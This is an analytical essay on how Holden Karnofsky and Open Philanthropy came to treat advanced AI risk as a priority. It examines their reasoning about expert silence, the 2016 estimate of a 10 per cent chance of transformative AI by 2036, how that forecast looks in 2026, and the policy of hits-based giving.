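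MIRI's leaders rejected the tiny-chance argument too, though Karnofsky was slow to appreciate this. He later cited his January 2014 meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as one reason he changed his mind about how they argued. In the transcript, *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky objects to treating all global catastrophes alike, since one with a 90 per cent chance of permanently curtailing humanity's future matters 90 times as much as one with a 1 per cent chance. Karnofsky came to believe that key staff at MIRI and FHI expected to show that their main scenarios had a probability of at least 1 per cent, or at least 10 per cent. He could therefore weigh the evidence for their claim as he would for any ordinary claim about the world.

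### Why silence looked like a rebuttal

When Karnofsky first encountered these ideas in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge them and looked for someone qualified. He assumed that more important topics were more likely to have a community of experts with recognisable credentials, and MIRI's staff did not seem to be those experts. He reasoned that if the real experts did not endorse MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state.

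In many fields, an outsider can sensibly take experts' silence about an idea as rejection. Physicists don't publish a refutation of every new perpetual-motion machine, but their silence does mean rejection, because they know a general reason why all such machines fail. Karnofsky looked for an equivalent reason in AI, and by 2012 his best guess was the tool-agent distinction. He could find no good answer to it from MIRI's supporters, and his friends in technical jobs often found the tool idea intuitive.

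By 2012 some experts had already looked at the problem, and those who rejected MIRI's approach had reasons different from the one Karnofsky attributed to them. In a 2011 exchange with Karnofsky about MIRI, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, a senior AI developer at Google, urging other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. In his reply on tool AI, Yudkowsky noted that the leading AI textbook devoted three and a half pages to AI risk and the Friendliness problem. He named researchers, including Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, who had written that MIRI's approach was silly because some other solution was obvious. They disagreed about which solution that was, but none of them had chosen tool AI, and neither had John McCarthy or Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field.

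### What changed between 2013 and 2015

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in machine learning. He gathered from them that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's topics or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. This evidence was second-hand, but it was the first he had about why those colleagues were silent on the risks.

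Karnofsky called the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the most dramatic part of the change. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more carefully, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a good deal of praise, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms uncompelling, and none of the AI researchers he read used anything like his tool-agent argument. After the Puerto Rico conference he considered his guess about hidden counterarguments "falsified", although he did not take the open letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom.

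He also learned more about the technology. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and Karnofsky came to think this might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, seemed to make it very hard for people to follow a system's reasoning, which they would need to do to use his tools. Both were direct reasons to take the danger more seriously, regardless of what the experts' silence meant.

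Karnofsky's use of researchers' silence about tools is harder to defend. Because AI researchers did not raise the tool-agent distinction, he thought it less likely to be important. He was still counting their silence against his own argument after he had stopped counting it against MIRI's. Their silence does show that the distinction was not the hidden rebuttal he had imagined. But if they had hardly thought about catastrophic risk, as he was coming to believe, they could easily have missed a good argument against it.

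By early 2015 Karnofsky had a new explanation for the absence of expert support. In his public summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The risks combined technical and social questions, did not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. In the longer document he added that nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and that he knew of no one who had clearly thought about the issues more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

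### How far weak criticism should move a reader

Karnofsky was choosing between two explanations, that experts had a rebuttal and that they had not looked. Let B be the first, L the second, and W the observation that only weak criticisms appear in print after a widely read book. Bayes' rule gives

P(B given W) = P(B) × P(W given B) / [P(B) × P(W given B) + P(L) × P(W given L)].

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the funders. Suppose a reader starts out like Karnofsky in 2012 and gives a 70 per cent probability to B, that experts have a rebuttal, and 30 per cent to L, that they have not looked. The reader thinks the danger has a 2 per cent chance of being serious under B and a 20 per cent chance under L, so the overall probability of serious danger starts at about 7 per cent. Weak criticism is likely if experts have not looked, so P(W given L) is 90 per cent. How far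 the probability of serious danger rises when the reader sees only weak criticism depends on how often experts who have a rebuttal would publish it.

| Experts who have a rebuttal | P(W given B) | Probability of B after seeing W | Probability that the danger is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| usually publish it | 20% | 34% | 14% |
| publish it half the time | 50% | 56% | 10% |
| seldom publish it | 80% | 67% | 8% |

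On the first assumption the weak criticisms double the probability of serious danger, and on the last they barely change it. To bring the chance of a hidden rebuttal below 5 per cent on this evidence alone, the reader would have to believe that experts who had one would publish it about 98 times in 100. "Falsified" was therefore too strong a word to rest on reviews of a book. Karnofsky also had evidence from his friends and from the conference, which pointed the same way as the reviews.

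In this example, a reader who becomes certain that experts have not looked at the question is still only 20 per cent confident. The reader would have that much confidence from the arguments alone, and explaining the experts' silence cannot raise it further.

Of the 18 respondents Edge listed to Lanier's talk, *The Myth Of AI*, only Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had made their careers in AI research, and Russell was worried. Weak arguments from the other 16, who included a geneticist, several physicists and the psychologist Steven Pinker, are little evidence of what AI researchers would have argued. As MIRI acknowledged at the time, some participants may also have been answering versions of the argument that they had heard elsewhere.

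Brooks's scepticism deserved more attention. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes from his essay "Mistaking Performance for Competence". He granted that a program for captioning photographs had done much better than specialists would have predicted, but he warned in his title against reading too much into such results. His warning is a reason to expect potentially dangerous machines to arrive later, but it does not show that they would be safe.

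Other published criticism came from people further outside the field. Utopia or Dystopia's survey of sceptics includes the philosopher John Searle, known for arguing that a computer can behave cleverly without understanding anything. This doesn't answer Bostrom, because a machine could do great harm without understanding. In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan replied point by point to a list of premises from Yudkowsky. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice, but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to tell whether he agreed. His answer suggests that good criticism was also scarce because able outsiders could not always tell what they were supposed to refute.

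### The 25 conversations of 2016

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked researchers directly, which it could have done a year earlier. Staff approached people in AI and machine learning whom they did not already know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. In the May 2016 post that made AI a major priority, it reported that it had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

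Open Philanthropy's staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. A couple of the people they spoke to were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers who they thought might also be highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the people they met had not spent much time on the question but, to the extent they had views, most seemed generally supportive of its goals. Karnofsky wrote that the conversations made him and his colleagues slightly more positive about the cause.

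The result fits the explanation that experts had not looked into the question, at least for the people in the sample. It is also some evidence that no rebuttal was widely known. If one senior researcher in five knew a decisive objection and would mention it if asked, the chance that none of 19 chosen at random would mention it is about 1.4 per cent (0.8¹⁹). If only one in 50 knew it, the chance rises to about 68 per cent. In its many conversations with people in the field, Open Philanthropy had heard no clear argument for confidence that catastrophic accidents would be easy to prevent. It could therefore be fairly sure that no such argument was common knowledge, but a few specialists might still have had one.

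The sample was not random, however, and the missing researchers were probably more sceptical than those interviewed. If "a couple" means two, strong sceptics made up 8 per cent of those interviewed. If all ten missing researchers were also strong sceptics, the share among the 35 would be 34 per cent. The true share probably lies between these figures, since some of the ten may have been busy. Researchers talking to a wealthy potential funder about its plans also had a reason to be agreeable. And if most of them had not thought about the risks, their support was no better evidence than their earlier silence. Karnofsky was therefore about right to update only slightly.

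The conversations were confidential, and Open Philanthropy did not publish even an anonymous list of the objections it heard, so outsiders could not tell whether the couple of highly sceptical researchers had better arguments than the contributors to Edge. The timing also limited what the exercise could do, because staff were asking for feedback on a plan already well advanced, and Karnofsky announced the priority while still hoping to hold many more conversations.

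### Whose expertise was relevant

Karnofsky was probably right that no discipline studied catastrophic AI risk as a whole, but several had expertise on parts of it. No single discipline covered nuclear winter in the early 1980s either, but atmospheric scientists could examine the claims about smoke and agronomists those about crops. Machine learning researchers knew something about how quickly systems improve and where they get stuck, as Dietterich had shown in his interview. Economists study how to get an agent to serve someone else's interests, and safety engineers study how complicated systems fail. Karnofsky's own best argument in 2012 had drawn on the experience of cryptographers. A funder could have broken the case for danger into separate claims and paid specialists to look for flaws in each.

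Karnofsky did rely on technical experts for narrower judgements. Open Philanthropy's May 2016 post describes AI researchers as the people best placed to judge which technical problems are tractable and which scientists are impressive. It also says that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's grant competition if non-technical staff had picked the winners. So Karnofsky trusted AI researchers to choose good research, but not to judge whether the danger justified funding it. There is a case for this division, since a good chemist need not be a good judge of the risk of chemical war. Its weakness is that the size of the danger partly depends on technical questions, such as how fast a system could gain new abilities.

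Another objection is that busy people may know a good rebuttal and never write it down. Karnofsky agreed that successful people were busy, but in his experience this often left them no time to think carefully about the topics that interested effective altruists, and their habits of thought were better suited to their own work. A successful machine learning researcher might never have thought about long-term risks. The literature would be thin under either explanation, so we can't tell from the published criticism which is right. The 25 conversations help to some extent, because talking for an hour takes much less effort than writing a paper.

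### Trust in a community that already agreed

As Karnofsky gave less weight to the experts' silence, he gave more to the views of effective altruists. In the early years he had found many of them hard to work with and too quick to draw strange conclusions from simple logic. By 2016 he considered the movement the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group" and the most likely place to find people who had thought hard about unusual topics and shared his basic aim of doing as much good as possible.

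However, AI was one of the main reasons for this new trust. Karnofsky had once seen the community's worry about AI as a strange obsession and now saw it as early insight. He also wrote that, as he grew more positive about the community, he became more inclined to believe that its arguments were well thought through, and that this affected his view of AI. His trust in the community and his concern about AI therefore reinforced each other. By 2016 the community had demonstrably got more people to pay attention to the danger, but nothing had yet happened to confirm that it was real, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the case was far from settled.

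He had other reasons for trust. Open Philanthropy had investigated many causes and come to think highly of several that effective altruists already favoured, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. This agreement is some evidence of effective altruists' good judgement, though less than it seems, because the two shared criteria for judging causes. The reasoning of particular people also impressed him, and he singled out Carl Shulman, who read the research he relied on as critically as GiveWell did.

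Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether his views had changed simply because his friends had. He thought his social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI and now led Open Philanthropy's grants to the effective altruism community. Beckstead had introduced him to some views held in that community. His other housemates were sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved in it. He said he had little social contact with other people in the movement, though a fair amount of contact through work.

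People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so this estimate deserves only modest weight. In his favour, some of the same people were around him before he changed his mind. Beckstead, Amodei and Tuna had all commented on a draft of the 2012 critique, and he had published it anyway. On the other hand, a person can come to share colleagues' assumptions without socialising with them. One of his own reservations about the cause, in May 2016, had been the danger of an "echo chamber" made up of close advisers and effective altruists.

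### Rules for the next "wacky" idea

Karnofsky had also become more open to unusual ideas in general. In 2007 he believed that reasoning alone seldom led anywhere useful, and that good ideas came from trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. Reading history made him less strict about this. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used simple logic to reach conclusions that his contemporaries found repugnant, many of which, such as equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery, now look far-sighted. Karnofsky knew that successful thinkers are better remembered than failed ones, but he thought this less of a problem because many scientists had been right repeatedly, sometimes in several fields. Their record shows only that some people reason unusually well, and a funder also has to recognise such people before anyone knows how their ideas turn out.

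He hoped to recognise the next such cause faster, and drew three rules from the experience:

- He would be less ready to treat a lack of endorsements from clearly qualified experts as evidence that an argument was invalid.
- He would give more weight to arguments that were getting significant attention from the relevant people among effective altruists.
- He would spend more time on ideas that sounded important but "wacky", and would require less proof before concluding that experts had failed to engage with them.

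Karnofsky kept one older rule, never to bet on a neglected and strange idea without investigating it thoroughly. Much depends on how careful that investigation is. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 such ideas are sound, and that an investigation approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the others. It will approve 4.5 sound ideas and 19 unsound ones, so about 19 per cent of the approved ideas will be sound. If more careful investigators wrongly approve only 10 per cent, the share rises to 32 per cent. The second rule can make wrong approvals more common, because investigators who turn to people already convinced of an idea are less likely to hear what is wrong with it. Karnofsky was also generalising from a case whose outcome nobody yet knew.

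He did not think he had been stubborn or had missed an obvious flaw in his logic before 2014. He thought his earlier views had been coherent and that it had taken new evidence to change them. He also allowed that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones, or more so, and said he would not necessarily think a reader unreasonable for holding his earlier position.

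## The estimate of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036

Karnofsky's new explanation for the experts' silence removed an objection to working on AI, but it did not show that powerful AI would arrive soon enough to concern a funder in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May of that year, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, by the spring of 2036, at 10 per cent or more. Open Philanthropy would not have ranked the cause so highly without this estimate.

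### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky's rough definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition and used it for the forecast. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
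- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The conditions on science and jobs concern what AI is able to do, so AI could meet them before anyone used it widely. Judging the science condition also requires hindsight, because people can't credit a technology with changing the world until it has done so.

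Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" or human-level AI. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it could not run a shop. This breadth raises the probability because AI can qualify in several ways, and he said it was important to his estimate. Economists have since adopted the term, as in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research volume.

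### How firmly he held the figure

Karnofsky put the probability at 10 per cent or more with "moderate robustness", and at 1 per cent or more with "high robustness". He meant that he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10 per cent or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1 per cent or more.

These statements about a future estimate also constrain the present one. Let q be the probability that the thorough investigation would give. A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of the values q might take, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose "fairly confident" means 75 per cent and "highly confident" means 97 per cent. Today's probability must then be at least

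0.75 × 0.10 + 0.22 × 0.01 ≈ 0.077.

That is a little short of 10 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, Karnofsky had to expect that an investigation that cleared the threshold would produce an estimate of about 13 per cent on average. His statements are consistent, but his stated confidence alone implies only that the chance is at least about 8 per cent.

In a companion post for Open Philanthropy, he explained that he had chosen 20 years because philanthropy often takes a very long time to pay off, especially when it builds up a research field, so a funder should treat something that might happen within 20 years as urgent. If he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority. The forecast also eased his old worry that the methods behind transformative AI would differ so much from those of 2016 that early safety research would be useless, since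 that is less likely if the technology comes soon.

Karnofsky's 10 per cent was the chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036, not the chance of a disaster. He expected AI to do good on the whole, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. He thought the stakes were large enough to outweigh the 90 per cent chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036. The estimate was his own, and Open Philanthropy later said in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that it had no institutional view on AI, although the forecast had helped to set its priorities.

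### Surveys and computing trends

Karnofsky began with expert opinion because he thought readers would expect it to be the most useful evidence. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but Karnofsky could find no systematic argument for this view and preferred surveys to individual remarks. The survey he considered most useful was Müller and Bostrom's, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2013 they asked the 100 most-cited living AI researchers when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For a 10 per cent chance, the median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. Nearly any such machine would also be transformative, so either date supported Karnofsky's estimate.

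Only 29 of the field's 100 most-cited researchers replied, and about 15 of them gave 2024 or an earlier year. If those who didn't reply were more sceptical, the typical view among the 100 was later. Müller and Bostrom also told people to assume that no major disruption would hold up science, whereas Karnofsky's figure had to allow for wars and depressions. They left anyone who ticked "never" out of the averages. Across all four groups they surveyed, only 2 of 170 people ticked it when asked for the year by which there would be a 10 per cent chance, but 28 did when asked about a 90 per cent chance. Leaving them out hardly affects the dates Karnofsky relied on most, but it weakens his further claim that surveys implied a 90 per cent chance well within 200 years, which he used to argue that the idea was not extreme.

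Karnofsky's main reservation was that most respondents had probably answered off the cuff, whereas good forecasters break a hard question into smaller ones. He thought the answers could be biased in either direction. Estimates might be too early because people who answer such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about AI, or underestimate the difficulties in fields they do not know. They might be too late if respondents projected past progress forward without allowing for the growth in money and researchers. His examples of that growth included Google's $500 million purchase of DeepMind and the $72 million reportedly raised by Vicarious, an AI company. Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote that Good Ventures was an investor in Vicarious.

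Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy, was also concerned that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later overconfident. The median date on a chart of published forecasts had moved back by about a year for every year that passed, as it would if forecasters always answered "in a few decades".

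Trends in computing helped even less. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and work out when a computer of that power will be affordable. One version implied that people could already rent such power for about $3 an hour, and others gave dates from about 2019 to 2087. Muehlhauser gave these calculations very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. The best-known extrapolations may also have influenced the experts in the surveys, so the two kinds of evidence may not be independent. He concluded that people knew "very little" about timelines, and his own 70 per cent interval ran from 10 to 120 years.

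### The list of core open problems

Karnofsky gave much more weight to a private exercise that addressed a basic uncertainty about how AI would advance. Each mental task, from reading a paper to planning an experiment, might need its own specialised algorithm, in which case progress would be slow and piecemeal. Or a few general methods might cover most tasks, so that a handful of breakthroughs could bring machines to human level in many fields at once. Karnofsky thought existing knowledge of AI and the brain was compatible with both possibilities.

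Recent results had made general methods look more plausible. In a yearly contest to label photographs, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, against 5.1 per cent for a trained human. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Another deep learning system had reached human-like performance on many Atari video games without special tuning for each, though a separate copy had to learn each game from scratch. Karnofsky considered it a realistic possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

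He relied on Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt to judge how plausible this was. Amodei and Olah now worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Over several months, the three advisers listed "core open problems", important kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not managed to reproduce in machines, and discussed research that might solve each one. Open Philanthropy then invited them to its offices with three other early-career researchers, whom Karnofsky did not name, and the six continued to refine the list.

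Karnofsky concluded from their discussions that the list of problems was not clearly long. Many of the problems might have overlapping solutions or be solved by better deep learning, and none clearly required decades of trial and error or new discoveries about the brain. A few, such as unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), might prove very hard and slow overall progress. Taken together, the participants' own estimates suggested a probability of at least 10 per cent for transformative AI by 2036.

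He acknowledged that they might have missed many problems, and this matters more than he allowed. He contrasted AI with growing meat from stem cells, where scientists can name several steps that will each take years. They can name those steps because they know fairly well what the finished product requires, whereas nobody in 2016 knew what a machine capable of original science would require. A short list of known obstacles could mean that such a machine was close, or that people understood the problem too poorly to see the others.

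Karnofsky did not expect to convince outsiders. At the end of his argument, he considered how a reader might check each part of it.

| Part of the argument | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI is possible in principle | Consult experts in several fields, who he thought would agree |
| Surveys and computing trends are compatible with the estimate | Repeat the search and analysis, though he did not think this evidence was enough by itself |
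| A few general insights might be enough | Consult experts, who he thought would accept that the question was open |
| Deep learning had made major advances | Read the published results, with technical help |
| The core open problems leave a real chance of success within 20 years | Become an expert, or get to know the advisers well enough to trust them |

Readers could therefore check everything except the list of problems, on which the estimate most depended. Karnofsky thought that sharing the list would not have helped much, because outsiders would still struggle to tell whether the problems were well chosen and how hard they were. Other researchers could have judged both, however, and pointed out what was missing. He hoped the six would publish the list but left the decision to them.

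### Whether 10 per cent escapes Pascal's mugging

In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected appeals to a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and he knew readers would ask whether he was now making one. He still held that failing to prove a probability low is no reason to call it high. But he argued that his estimate was different because it came from an investigation that could have led him to a much lower figure if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had been less optimistic.

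He also believed he could distinguish a 10 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance. He gave stem-cell meat a 5 per cent chance or less of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and gave a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers the same chance of reaching the market. Both estimates excluded cases in which AI was a main cause of the advance.

Karnofsky is right that 10 per cent is not a tiny probability, but his comparisons show only that he ranked AI above cultured meat, not that either number was accurate. Distinguishing a forecaster whose "5 per cent" events happen 5 per cent of the time from one whose "5 per cent" events happen 10 per cent of the time takes about 150 resolved forecasts at conventional error rates, and nobody has such a record for 20-year predictions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts of ten years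 or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to judge.

One of Karnofsky's arguments comes close to the kind he rejected. He could find no solid justification for going below 10 per cent, but he also said there was no solid basis for any estimate. Having no reason to go lower supports 10 per cent only if it is a sensible starting point.

History suggests a starting estimate somewhat below 10 per cent. Two such transitions in about 10,000 years imply a 0.4 per cent chance of another, from any cause, in any 20-year period, while one in the last 300 years implies 6 to 7 per cent. Karnofsky argued that each transition had sped up innovation and so made another more likely, which favours the higher figure. His *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) reports a later Open Philanthropy estimate of 8 per cent by 2036, based only on how long people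 had tried to build transformative AI and how much they had invested. If the starting point is 6 to 8 per cent, an estimate of 10 per cent did not require strong evidence from deep learning.

Even if transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, a funder may still be relying on a tiny probability, because it has to multiply the stakes by the chance that its money prevents a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI, a 10 per cent chance that it would then lead to catastrophe, and a grant programme that lowers this danger by one part in 1,000. The programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It might still be worth the money, but Karnofsky had not investigated the second and third numbers in a way comparable to the first.

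### Chosen advisers, private conversations and false alarms

Karnofsky himself acknowledged the most obvious objection, that his three main advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, were early in their careers, and did not represent the field. He defended relying on them because they did cutting-edge research and he had no access to similar discussions among other people. Ideally, he thought, leading researchers from many areas would have debated the question at length and then perhaps made forecasts by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. He doubted that they would give up the time.

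Friendship is no reason to ignore informed people, but six friends and colleagues do not count as six independent witnesses. If n estimates are equally reliable and every pair has correlation r, their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For six people and a correlation of 0.6, the answer is 1.5. The real correlation was probably high, since the group worked on the list together and some of its members had influenced one another for years.

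In his confidential conversations with other AI researchers, Karnofsky saw few signs that his conclusions were "clearly unreasonable". That is a weak test, because a researcher who privately favoured 2 per cent might not call 10 per cent unreasonable. He could have asked each of them for their own estimate instead.

AI's history of failed predictions was another reason for doubt. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. Muehlhauser reviewed this history and found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which researchers became much more cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. He also found that people exaggerate the early hype. In a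 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27 per cent of those who answered expected human-level machines within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky said that a magazine had invented his most notorious prediction.

Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the early optimists. He discounted researchers' enthusiasm somewhat, but did not think one clear period of false alarm justified discounting it much further. A better reply would have been that he was claiming only a 10 per cent chance, and the failure of confident predictions is little evidence against that. If someone had given transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the 20-year periods beginning in 1956, 1976 and 1996, the probability of it arriving in none of them would have been 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

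### How the estimate looks in late 2026

More than nine years remain until 2036, but AI has already become far more capable. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that the "capabilities explosion" technologists predicted is already happening. They point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that hundreds of economists signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years.

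The economy has changed much less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI had so far had small effects on American jobs and productivity, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. AI has not yet caused a change comparable to the industrial revolution, so it does not meet Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI.

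The detailed definition is harder to apply, because AI may be able to do more work than it is used for. Much of the world's work in 2016 took place on farms, building sites and shop floors, where better software alone is not enough. Because office work pays more, AI could be able to do work that earns half of the world's wages before it can do half of the world's jobs. In science, AI may already be able to develop a technology that later transforms the world, but nobody could know that yet.

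Whether transformative AI has arrived by 2036 may therefore depend on the definition. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a later forecast for Open Philanthropy, used a stricter definition, quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The industrial revolution sped up world growth about tenfold, from roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, so she required software that could raise growth from 2 or 3 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent if people used it wherever it was profitable.

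*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the economy up to 2030. Even in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches only 15 per cent. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 or 5 per cent as a baseline. If they are right, AI could satisfy Karnofsky's condition on jobs or science by 2036 and still fall far short of Cotra's test. The estimate of "at least 10 per cent" now looks cautious as a forecast of AI's abilities, but it remains reasonable and unproven as a forecast of a new industrial revolution by 2036.

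### Whether progress vindicates the funders

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and criticised the movement's attention to AI in an article for *Vox*. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, and that he now had much more trust in the people who had taken it seriously. He does not say that they were right about how dangerous AI is. He discloses that he works for Open Philanthropy under its new name.

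The forecast has the best claim to vindication, more for its reasoning than for its number. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, 10 per cent will have been a much better estimate than 1 per cent, but a much worse one than 50 per cent. If it does not arrive, 10 per cent and 1 per cent will have been almost equally good estimates. Karnofsky's technical reasoning is easier to credit. He took seriously the possibility that deep learning would spread across many kinds of intellectual work with only a few more breakthroughs, when many people he spoke to expected progress to need a great many specialised insights. One contributor to the 2025 discussion called this part of his post "pretty prescient".

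Yudkowsky had started that discussion to make the opposite complaint, that the funders expected AI much too late. He does not think the 10 per cent figure excuses them. He compares it to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship declaring a 10 per cent chance that the ship will go down as early as next week, just as a few passengers are starting to listen to warnings. *Where AI forecasting stands today* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives this complaint some support, because it still put the chance by 2036 at "more than" 10 per cent and reached about 50 per cent only by 2060.

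A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy replied that almost everyone else in 2016 thought such AI was a long way off. Open Philanthropy saw a real chance of it within two decades and put a lot of effort into preparing, which the researcher called a great decision in hindsight. This seems a fairer judgement of Open Philanthropy's position in 2016 than Yudkowsky's, because the funders, unlike the man in the suit, were spending money on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon. Yudkowsky's criticism has more force against the later forecasts, made when there was more evidence of rapid progress.

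Greater ability does not mean that AI will escape human control, or that people will use it to cause a catastrophe, but it does rule out the view that nobody need think about the problem for a century. The leading researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2024 for a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI, but on average they put the probability of an "extremely bad" result for humanity at 8 per cent and of a good one at 60 per cent. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against these risks, since Karnofsky said in 2016 that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the systems of the time.

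AI's progress also cannot show that the early grants were useful. It makes safety research more relevant, but companies have their own reasons to want reliable products that they understand, and they might have paid for similar research anyway. Early attention to AI could even have done harm by drawing talent and money into building it faster. Matthews credits Olah, an early believer, with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But Olah was employed at Google when he advised Karnofsky, so his work is better evidence of his foresight than of what grants achieved.

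Whether the method is sound is a separate question, because a poor method can produce a good forecast. Suppose a reader gives even odds that relying on a few trusted insiders is a sound way to make such decisions. If a sound method would pick a technology that takes off 30 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 10 per cent of the time, a single success raises the reader's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. This is a substantial increase, but it still leaves a 25 per cent chance that the method is unsound and the success was luck. A fair test would also count unusual predictions by confident insiders that proved wrong.

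More conventional methods did not obviously do better. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that practised forecasters in 2022 expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million, and thought that these forecasters, like most other people, had massively underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. Karnofsky's advisers were well placed to make better predictions. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, one of the companies responsible for that progress, so they were partly forecasting what people like themselves would do.

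Matthews now takes the same community's other surprising predictions more seriously. That is sensible for predictions about what AI will be able to do next, because its members had relevant knowledge and events have tested their forecasts. It is much less clear that their estimates of the risk of catastrophe deserve the same trust, since they disagree widely about it.

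## Funding without strong evidence: hits-based giving and two disputed grants

Karnofsky's forecast depended on a list of problems that only he and a few advisers had seen. GiveWell could not have recommended a charity on that basis, and by 2016 he had decided that Open Philanthropy should not follow GiveWell's rules. In April, a month before he made AI a major priority, he set out a policy of "hits-based giving", under which most grants might fail as long as a few succeeded on a very large scale. Open Philanthropy soon took this approach with two AI grants that people still argue about: $500,000 to MIRI in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

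### The policy of April 2016

Karnofsky started from two $1 million grants that he considered equally promising, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He was even open to work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. The comparison depends heavily on the 10 per cent estimate. If the real chance is 5 per cent, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one, and if it is 20 per cent, it prevents 1,000, twice as many. Someone making a new kind of grant has no record of similar grants to help estimate the real chance. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, keeps the example but adds that the staff's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. That can be a reason to choose the safer grant.

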